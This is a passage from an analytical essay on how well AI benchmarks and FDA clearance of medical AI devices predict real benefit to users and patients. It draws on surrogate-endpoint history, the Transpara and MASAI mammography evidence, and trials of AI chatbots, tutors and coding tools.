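*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the last two checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly with each other. Among capability benchmarks, tests labelled "reasoning" often agreed with tests labelled "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with each other. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model,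 so buyers may mistake a measure of reasoning for evidence of fairness.

Developers have responded to complaints about artificial tests with economic benchmarks such as GDPval, which imitate paid professional work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared four of these with eight other benchmarks, using 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve. A single underlying factor accounted for most of what the scores had in common, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group. Yet several factors together predicted a model's economic scores slightly better than one general index did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. So these benchmarks may measure something that exam scores miss, but it is not clearly a distinct ability to do paid work. Zhu did not study whether models with higher scores make people more productive.

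Better benchmarks can solve only some of this. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) separates assumptions about the task, such as that test questions resemble what patients type, from assumptions about the outcome, such as that a right answer leads to a right decision. Benchmark designers can fix the task assumptions by collecting real conversations, but testing the outcome assumptions requires observing what people do after they get an answer. In the one health trial that the paper re-analysed, failures of the outcome assumptions accounted for about half the gap between benchmark results and results in use.

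### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, premature heartbeats looked to cardiologists like an excellent surrogate for sudden death. Many people have them after a heart attack, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it was reasonable to expect that the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by enrolling patients whose premature beats a drug could suppress and randomly assigning them to the drug or a placebo. The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs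 were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

Construct validity would not have prevented the harm, because the premature beats were real and the drugs did suppress them. Other convenient measures, such as fainting and other non-fatal events, would also have misled the investigators, since these were about equally common in both groups.

### When a surrogate can be trusted

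In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal criterion for a surrogate. Let Z be the treatment a patient received, S the surrogate and T the outcome that matters. The criterion is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once you know a patient's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they had tells you nothing more about how they will fare. The whole effect of the treatment has to pass through S. Prentice also required that S predict T at all, so that P(T | S) differs from P(T). (For survival data, *Informed decision‐making* gives the same condition in terms of the hazard, which is the risk of the event at a given moment for people who have not yet had it.)

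The heart drugs broke the rule. If fewer premature beats meant fewer deaths, and the drugs affected survival only by reducing those beats, fewer of the treated patients would have died. That did not happen, so the drugs must also have had another effect, which the investigators still had not identified when they published their final results.

Prentice's criterion is hard to verify. Researchers usually check whether the treatment's effect on the outcome stops being statistically significant once they adjust for the surrogate, as in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis. But a trial can pass that check because it is too small to detect the effect that remains. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but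 of limited practical use. The criterion is even harder to verify for a benchmark, because it requires measuring the surrogate and the outcome on the same person, whereas a benchmark scores a model's answers and the benefit is to users, who don't take the test.

Statisticians therefore also look across trials. For each trial, they take the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *a*, and its effect on the real outcome, *b*. They then ask how well *a* predicts *b*, often using the squared correlation:

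R² = cov(*a*, *b*)² / (var(*a*) × var(*b*))

An R² near 1 means that a new treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients well, provided that the new treatment resembles the old ones. An R² near 0 means that the effect on the surrogate doesn't predict the effect on patients, at least not linearly.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that the two tests can give opposite answers. If each new version of an AI tutor scored higher on a maths benchmark and also responded faster, and pupils benefited only from the speed, benchmark gains would predict learning gains across trials without contributing to them. The prediction would fail once a developer raised the score without making the tutor faster. This is a serious worry for benchmarks in particular, because developers can train directly for the score.

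### What it would take to validate a benchmark

To validate a benchmark as a surrogate, a researcher needs many pairs of results, each with a change in the benchmark score and the resulting change in a measured benefit to users. One pair isn't enough, because the relationship it shows could be a coincidence.

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, calculated what a company could do with such pairs. In one example, a customer support agent's benchmark is a fairly good surrogate, with an R² of 0.6. The company will release a change without a live trial only if the risk that the change fails to help customers is at most 10%. Even if the company knew the relationship exactly, the benchmark alone would let it release just 14% of changes and reject another 6%. It would have to run a randomised trial of the remaining 80%.

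In practice the company has to estimate the relationship from past changes. Schultzberg simulated this with a 5% limit on bad releases. With 100 past changes to learn from, the company's rule exceeded the limit in 20% of simulations, and with 400 it did so in 6%. A developer that released five models a year and ran a proper user trial of each would take 20 years to collect 100 pairs for a single use.

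The pairs also have to be comparable. Schultzberg gives an example in which the benchmark has no predictive value within either of two groups of changes, but pooling the groups gives a squared correlation (R²) of 0.81. Something similar could easily happen with successive generations of models. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind benchmark scores, so almost anything else that improved over the same years will appear related to those scores. Noise in both measurements can cause the opposite error, reducing a true R² of 0.6 to 0.24 in the data.

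Some attempts have used real data, but none has gone as far as user benefit. Schultzberg's used 183 pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, but the ratings barely predicted whether people clicked (R² = 0.023). By Schultzberg's rule, a new headline would have had to beat the old one by 134 points before an editor could skip the live test, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Measuring clarity more precisely would not fix this, because the measure has to be related to the outcome. The weak relationship isn't very surprising, since a headline that gives away the point leaves less reason to click.

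Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, had much more data, comparing predictions with results for 489 pairs of assistant versions in 27 live experiments at Meta. Their basic score came from a classifier trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. In the final batch of 113 comparisons, the score predicted the wrong direction 31 times, while a formula that combined it with other information never did. All 31 errors came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers, and the formula corrected them largely because one of its inputs was which model belonged to the higher tier. When the models came from the same tier, the formula's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

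The outcome in that work was engagement, roughly how much people used the assistant. Engagement is itself a doubtful surrogate for benefit, because people return to a tutor that does their homework, not only to one that teaches them well.

The most encouraging result comes from Nubank, a digital bank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) plotted test failures against customer satisfaction for successive versions of an agent that answers "Where is my card?", and customers were more satisfied with versions that failed fewer tests. But the tests were drawn from failures in the same product, and the later versions could also do more, such as order a replacement card. Around ten versions of one agent are weak support for a general rule, but validating a benchmark would require this kind of evidence.

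A quicker way to collect pairs is to test many models at once. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no AI, and measured how long they took and how good their work was. Such an experiment can yield 13 pairs in a few weeks instead of a few years, although they would all concern the same few tasks.

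### Compared with what?

A trial measures a difference, so someone has to decide what to compare the product with. A patient choosing whether to consult the symptom adviser wants to know whether it is better than no tool, or than the search engine they use now. A health service that plans to close its nurse telephone line needs to compare the adviser with the nurse. The "median clinician" standard that some people propose for medical AI is a similar comparison. The developer mostly cares whether the new model beats the previous one. That comparison resembles the one in 510(k) clearance and has the same weakness, because each product in a long line can match the one before without anyone showing that the original worked.

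The Nubank results depend heavily on what the AI is compared with. The satisfaction score for the card agent was 37 points higher than for the baseline version and 10 points lower than for expert human agents. For the agent that deals with overdue loans, the figures were 40 points higher and 23.6 points lower. The card agent's baseline was easy to beat because it could do little more than search a knowledge base and hand customers over to a person. The true gap between the AI and human agents may be wider than these figures suggest, because the AI agents pass on conversations they can't handle and the human scores may include those harder cases.

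So the same agent is a clear success for a bank that had only the baseline, but worse for customers who used to reach an expert. A larger trial would make both numbers more precise without showing which of them matters. The best default comparator is probably whatever the intended users would otherwise have done, but that varies enormously for a general purpose model. The same answer about an eviction notice could harm a tenant who has a solicitor and help one who can't afford a solicitor. A company that chooses its own comparator will also be tempted to choose a weak one. If it advertises the model as a replacement for an expert, it should have to test the model against an expert.

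### Who has to benefit?

In Merali's experiment, participants earned a fixed $15 for each acceptable piece of work, plus a bonus if it was good. AI raised their basic pay from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute because they finished sooner, and they kept the time they saved. A salaried consultant who saved the same amount of time on a report would probably get another report to write, and most of the gain would go to the employer.

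The AI Now Institute argues that measures of efficacy should not rest only or mainly on profit or growth. It also points out that the people an AI system affects most are often not its users, as when employers, banks or the police use one on people with less power. Nubank's loan agent is a mild example. It offers repayment plans to customers who have fallen behind, and those customers rated it much more highly than the old system. But their ratings don't show whether they were out of debt a year later, and the bank's interest in that outcome is not quite the same as theirs.

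Some benefits also disappear when everyone has them. A model that writes covering letters may well help an applicant whose rivals write their own. If every applicant uses it, nobody gains an advantage and recruiters have more letters to read. A trial that gave the model to a random half of applicants would correctly find a benefit to users, but that result would be a poor guide to the effects of general release. This is why adding up results from Fryback and Thornbury's fifth level isn't enough to reach the sixth.

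Drug regulators mostly avoid having to decide whose benefit to measure, because the person who takes a drug is usually the one it is meant to help. An evaluator of a general purpose model would have to specify who is meant to benefit as well as the use. Even if the trial's main endpoint concerns the user, the evaluator should at least count harm to other people.

### Whether general models have an agreed endpoint

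The AI Now Institute thinks drug regulators have a comparatively straightforward job because they can judge whether a drug works by an agreed endpoint. It thinks evaluating an AI system involves more variables and needs expertise from every field in which people use it. On this view, requiring proof of efficacy would start an unresolvable argument about what to measure.

Usable endpoints already exist. Researchers can time people's work, have experts count mistakes without knowing who had AI, and test pupils some weeks later, without the model, to see what they have learned. Merali had little difficulty choosing measures for three professions. With AI, the average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale, and people finished sooner.

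The reply seems mostly right, because medicine has no single agreed endpoint either. It has separate endpoints for heart attacks, depression and bowel cancer, and the AI Now Institute itself acknowledges that the FDA's history is full of disputes about how to measure what drugs do. Once someone has specified a use for an AI model, such as drafting leases or teaching algebra, finding a reasonable endpoint is usually manageable.

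The three popular endpoints, learning, error rate and time saved, differ in how directly they measure a benefit. Learning is close to what a pupil wants from a tutor, though a test score is a surrogate for being able to use the algebra later. An error rate is also a surrogate, because most mistakes in a lease never matter but one may cause the tenant to lose their home. Time saved is a process measure in a hospital, where the patient doesn't care how quickly the radiologist worked, but it may be nearly the whole benefit for a freelance translator who charges by the page. A trial should measure time and errors together, since anyone can finish faster by checking less.

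Some common uses have no obvious endpoint, even when described precisely. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening about their divorce might want comfort, a clearer head or just company. Researchers could give them a well-being questionnaire, count how often they see their friends, or ask them a year later whether the conversations helped. These measures could easily give conflicting results, and the trial's designers would have to pick one before it began and defend the choice.

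## What the clearance of medical AI devices has required

Makers of medical AI already have to submit evidence to a regulator before they sell their products. By December 5, 2025, the FDA had allowed 1,357 AI-enabled devices onto the American market, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues, and 78% of them were for radiology. Most are narrow products. A program that looks for lung nodules on CT scans has a written intended use, a trained user and fairly obvious endpoints, so it avoids most of the problems that make a general purpose model hard to judge. If a premarket requirement leads to proof of benefit anywhere in AI, it should do so for these devices.

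### What a 510(k) file contains

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 877 of 903 devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed (the predicate).

One of them is Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. It marks suspicious spots and gives the whole exam a score from 1 to 10. The file that the FDA (2024) published for version 2.1.0 shows how the company made its case:

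1. ScreenPoint picked a predicate, which was its own earlier version, Transpara 1.7.2.
2. It showed that the two had the same intended use. Both help doctors who are reading mammograms, and neither is meant to replace the doctor's judgement. By law the FDA generally settles this point from the labelling that the company proposes.
3. It listed the technical differences. Version 2.1.0 had new algorithms and could compare a woman's images with her earlier ones. The company stated that these changes raised no different questions of safety and effectiveness.
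4. It ran the new version on 10,207 exams that clinics in seven EU countries and the United States had already collected. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 1,350 of them.

The software found 95.2% of the cancers on ordinary digital mammograms (its sensitivity) at a setting that correctly passed 80% of the cancer-free exams (its specificity). Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.960, which means it would score a randomly chosen exam with cancer higher than a randomly chosen one without cancer 96% of the time.

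These are good results, but no radiologist took part in the test, so it did not measure whether doctors read better with the software. About 13% of the exams showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening. The company reported no deviations in any subgroup, but some subgroups were small. The file lists 37 cancers in Black women. If the software had found 35 of them, its true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%.

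The FDA's rules for this type of software require the maker to describe how it tested whether the device will improve doctors' detection and diagnosis. But according to Innolitics (2024), the testing may consist of standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons "and/or a reader study", in which radiologists read a set of images with and without the software. According to *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center brief by Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), clearance means that the device meets the legal standard relative to its predicate, and does not validate any clinical benefit.

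### How evidence passes down a chain of predicates

Version 2.1.0 was at least the sixth Transpara release the FDA had cleared in six years. For the clearance in November 2018, Innolitics (2018) lists a reader study on past mammograms. For version 1.5.0, a year later, ScreenPoint ran no new clinical study. It tested the software alone and, according to Innolitics, cited a reader study of the predicate, version 1.3.0.

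In a new reader study for version 1.6.0, 18 radiologists read 240 three-dimensional exams from one manufacturer's machines, and their average AUC rose from 0.833 to 0.863 with the software's help (Innolitics, 2020). The company then went back to testing the software alone, using 9,122 exams for version 1.7.0 in 2021 (Innolitics) and 10,690 for version 1.7.2 in 2022 (Innolitics, 2022).

Performance could drift downward over such a chain. If the FDA accepted each new version as equivalent when its AUC was no more than 0.02 below that of the version before, then after five new versions the AUC could be 0.10 below the original's, even though each version had met the requirement. This doesn't seem to have happened to Transpara, whose scores went up. Version 1.7.0, for example, reached 0.949 on ordinary mammograms, against 0.929 for its predicate.

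The other worry does apply to Transpara, because the case for each later version still depends on the assumption that radiologists read better with the software. The evidence for that comes from reader studies of earlier versions, the last of which found a modest gain among 18 people reading 240 exams. Radiologists might gain more from better software, or they might start to rely on it and look less carefully, and a standalone test can't show which will happen.

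(Transpara is one of the better-documented products. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, cite earlier work which found that a third of the AI devices with 510(k) clearance descend from devices that contained no AI. Windecker and colleagues add that a device can serve as a predicate even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.)

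### How much evidence the cleared devices have

Three research teams have gone through the FDA's list and counted the evidence behind it.

| | Lin and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 691, to July 2023 | 903, to August 2024 | 1,357, to December 2025 |
| Main place searched | FDA decision summaries | FDA website and summaries | Trial registrations linked from FDA summaries |
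| Devices with a study | 368 (53%) gave a study design | 505 (56%) reported a clinical performance study | 34 (2.5%) had a registered trial |
| Randomised trials | 6 | 12 | Not given, but 62% of the studies were observational |
| Devices with patient outcomes | 3 | Not counted | 3 |

The drop from over half to 2.5% comes from how a study is defined, not from a decline in standards. Lin and colleagues counted any summary that described a study design, including a software check. The median sample size was 300 among summaries that gave one. Of the 305 summaries that gave the timing, 252 described studies that used only existing data.

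Windecker and colleagues asked whether the results would hold for other patients. For 218 devices, the company stated that it had done no clinical performance study. Of the 505 devices that had one, 145 came with separate information for men and women and 117 with information by age. A hospital with unusually old patients would therefore struggle to learn from the public file whether a device suits them.

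The 2026 census by Abulibdeh and colleagues applied the strictest standard. Of the 34 devices with a registered trial, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and three-quarters of the trials had 500 participants or fewer. Trials were registered for three of the 1,059 radiology devices, 12 of the 126 heart devices and none of the 22 anaesthesiology devices.

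These figures probably make the evidence look somewhat thinner than it is. All three teams worked mainly from public documents, and a company may have shown the FDA more than the public summary mentions. Lin and colleagues counted individual clearances, so a product like Transpara appears several times, and a trial of one version counts only for that version's entry. The list also contains products for which an outcome trial would be odd, such as a family of PET scanners in Lin's study with an AI feature that compensates for the patient's breathing.

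The census also has no comparison group of devices without AI, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't show that AI devices are worse tested than others. But even if it missed nine out of ten outcome trials, the true number would be about 30 out of 1,357.

### Computer-aided detection

An earlier generation of mammogram software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks areas of concern, and the radiologist decides whether to follow up each mark. The FDA approved it in 1998 through premarket approval, the strictest route, so the weaknesses of 510(k) clearance can't explain what followed.

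Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

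Early laboratory studies in favour of computer-aided detection (CAD) showed that the programs could mark cancers on selected mammograms. Lehman and colleagues studied ordinary practice, comparing 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. They used cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

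| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 exams | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The two-point difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval, taken at face value, allows for an improvement of at most about one percentage point. CAD was, however, associated with more findings of ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000), an early form of cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue.

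Among the 107 radiologists who read images both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The study also wasn't randomised, and radiologists may have used CAD for the harder images. Such selection would have to be strong to hide a large benefit, though.

Software that finds cancers can still fail to help radiologists find them. Lehman and colleagues work through the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises sensitivity by 20% and so finds about one extra cancer for every 1,000 women. To catch that cancer, radiologists would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones. A missing mark may also mislead them. In an earlier reader study, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal when CAD had left it unmarked, at least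 for lesions without calcium deposits.

By 2015 CAD cost the United States over $400 million a year. "CAD is a story of getting ahead of ourselves," Lehman told AuntMinnie in *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*. Joshua Fenton, a physician who had studied CAD, argued in a commentary adapted by MDedge that Congress should end Medicare coverage of CAD. He also thought society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies prove that they work in practice and are worth their cost.

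### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers have since tested the newer software much more rigorously in a trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the ordinary screening programme to one of two groups.

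In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, the software scored each exam first. One radiologist then read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also see the software's marks.

The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be aggressive. The rate is still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, but it is much closer than an AUC to what women care about.

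An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. As *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, which just missed statistical significance. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results that January:

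| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that the AI method would count as non-inferior if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93, but a difference of 11 cases could well be due to chance (p=0.41). A trial would need over a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of that size.

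The trial's firmer gains are in detection and workload. According to Lund University, screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The sensitivity figures and the number of interval cancers together imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. The next screening round would presumably have caught some of the other 65 or so, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial can't yet show how many cancers belong to each group.

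MASAI also tested AI against Swedish practice. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so an American clinic would want to know whether one reader with AI does better than one reader without. The American label also presents Transpara as an aid during reading, not as a way to decide how many people should read each mammogram. No trial has reported on deaths, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature from 2015 to 2025, points out that the evidence for higher detection comes from one randomised trial in one country with one AI system.

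Even so, this is far better evidence than most cleared devices have, and the 2026 census seems to have missed it. MASAI is registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, and Abulibdeh and colleagues cite its early results in their introduction. But they list no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States, though one trial's location is unknown. This is probably because they looked for links in FDA summaries, and ScreenPoint's summary for version 1.7.0 relies on a standalone test.

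CAD and Transpara 1.7.0 both had favourable evidence that they could pick out cancers on collected images. In practice, CAD brought no visible improvement, while Transpara apparently brought one. Modern software is more accurate and the Swedes used it differently, which helps explain the difference, but it would have been hard to predict from the laboratory results alone.

### The case for clearing devices on accuracy

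The present system has a reasonable defence. The FDA matches its demands to the risk, and a program that marks spots on an image doesn't treat patients itself. A qualified doctor looks at the same image and can overrule it. Where doctors already know how much a correct answer helps patients, better accuracy may be all the evidence they need, just as nobody asks for a trial showing that a more accurate thermometer improves survival.

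Trials are also slow and expensive. Sandalow and colleagues report that some manufacturers have abandoned promising tools because of the cost and complexity of getting authorisation, while others avoid making medical claims to stay outside FDA regulation. Stricter requirements would probably lead more manufacturers to do the same. And software changes faster than trials finish. By the time the final MASAI results came out, the FDA had cleared at least two newer versions of Transpara.

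The argument that a doctor is present is the weakest of these, because CAD always had a radiologist in charge, and the most plausible explanations for its failure concern how radiologists respond to its marks. The argument that the risk is low also needs care, because small effects add up over many exams. Lehman and colleagues cite an estimate of 38.8 million mammograms a year in the United States. If the two-point drop in sensitivity were real, and radiologists used CAD for 83% of screening exams, as they did in the 2012 data, they would miss roughly 2,600 more cancers a year.

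The point about changing versions is serious, but a newer version doesn't necessarily improve on every kind of cancer. *Performance across different versions* compared Transpara 2.1 with version 1.7 on past exams. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer software was therefore better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not the ones they missed. An accuracy test made up mostly of cancers caught by screening would show an improvement that didn't extend to women with interval cancers.

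MASAI enrolled women who were already coming for screening, and Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity paid for it. One year of American spending on CAD would surely have covered a very large trial. The trial does need to be large enough. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, which may be plenty for a device used in intensive care. In breast screening, 2,000 women would produce three or four interval cancers in total, too few to learn much from.

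Researchers can therefore come close to proving that a narrow tool benefits patients, if someone funds the work and waits for the results. The FDA can ask for more than a standalone test, and it has drafted guidance on when a 510(k) submission may need clinical data. For Transpara 1.7.0, it accepted the standalone test and cleared the software in 112 days. The MASAI researchers began enrolling women two months before that clearance, but did not report until January 2026 whether more cancers were diagnosed between screenings when the same version was used.

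## Whether benchmark gains predict real-world benefit

Critics of benchmarks argue that a higher score doesn't imply a greater benefit to users, because the benefit also depends on things outside the model. For example, if a chatbot scores 70% on a medical exam this year and its successor scores 90% next year, people who ask the successor about their symptoms may not do any better.

Real-world tasks differ from benchmark tasks, since a patient's first message often omits relevant symptoms that an exam question would include. Users also differ, and a nurse and a frightened parent may do different things with the same answer. The benefit also depends on the workflow, meaning who does what, in which order, and who checks it. A programmer who gets code in ten minutes gains little if a colleague takes two days to review it. Incentives differ too, since a developer wants a high score and a pupil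 may only want to get the homework done.

People draw conclusions of very different strength from this:

1. Benchmark scores predict nothing about benefit.
2. They predict which of two models will help more, but not by how much.
3. They predict benefit only within a given workflow, so a prediction that holds for nurses with a checklist may fail for patients at home.

A few clear cases in which higher benchmark scores went with more real-world benefit would refute the claim that scores predict nothing. Testing the claim about workflow requires putting the same model into two workflows and comparing the results.

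### People with symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested chatbots both alone and with members of the public using them. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

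When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that roughly 45% of its answers included one.

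The losses happened at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the real conversations, well below 95%, partly because people had left out symptoms. Participants then left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. They had little basis for choosing among them, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% were correct. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

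Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. They picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where people scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients, played by another language model, predicted human results little better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

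The participants weren't ill, and each earned £2.25. Someone with a real headache could answer follow-up questions from experience but might be too frightened to read carefully, so it isn't clear which way this biases the result. All three models also date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether those gains would help users. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. A model that questions people as a doctor does might get much of the rest, so there is some reason for optimism.

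GPT-4o did better in a different workflow. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. The software read the clinician's notes during the visit and raised an alert when it detected a likely mistake. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. Penda had to coach its staff to act on the alerts before the tool made much difference. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study.

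The two studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The Kenyan clinicians had training, and they didn't have to decide what to tell the model, because it worked from notes they were writing anyway. But the comparison does show that GPT-4o's score on a medical exam, which was the same in Nairobi as in Britain, would have been a poor guide to whether the model helped.

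### Pupils with a tutor

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, made a cleaner comparison by giving similar pupils two versions of the same model. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths in 2023 with one of these versions of GPT-4 or with only their notes and textbook. One version was an ordinary chatbot. The other was given solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

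Practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the tutor version. The pupils then sat an exam without any AI. Compared with pupils who had never had a chatbot, those who had practised with the ordinary one scored 17% lower, and those who had practised with the tutor version scored about the same.

An evaluator who looked only at practice results would have concluded that both versions were effective and that the tutor version was much better. The tutor version was better, but it brought no detectable gain, and the other version did harm. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a stronger one would presumably give fewer wrong answers. But accuracy wasn't the whole problem, because a pupil can copy a correct answer at least as easily as a wrong one.

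Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had more mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger pupils gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their small gains were much like those Khan Academy brings without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares sections of the same course, across 30 instructors at an American university, and finds that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

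A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil in the middle of the class up to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same pupil down to about the 36th. A difference that large is hard to attribute to the models' maths scores. The Tennessee result has little to do with how good the tutor was, because a better model doesn't help pupils who don't open it.

The teachers in Sierra Leone may well deserve the credit, but the trials also differ in the pupils' ages, the schools and what the control group had instead. Google was also testing its own product. A trial that gave the same tutor to some classes with a teacher leading and to others without one would provide much stronger evidence of the teachers' effect than these three trials do.

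### Programmers

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial of AI programming tools with 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they already wanted to do in their own code, and the researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

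Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used, could fix 62% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software. Across the 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

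Developers who thoroughly know a million lines of code are hard to help. Much of what these developers knew about their projects wasn't written down, so the model couldn't use it, and they spent time checking and discarding its output. The result was therefore always a poor guide to how a beginner would do on a new project, though people often cited it as if it applied to all programming.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

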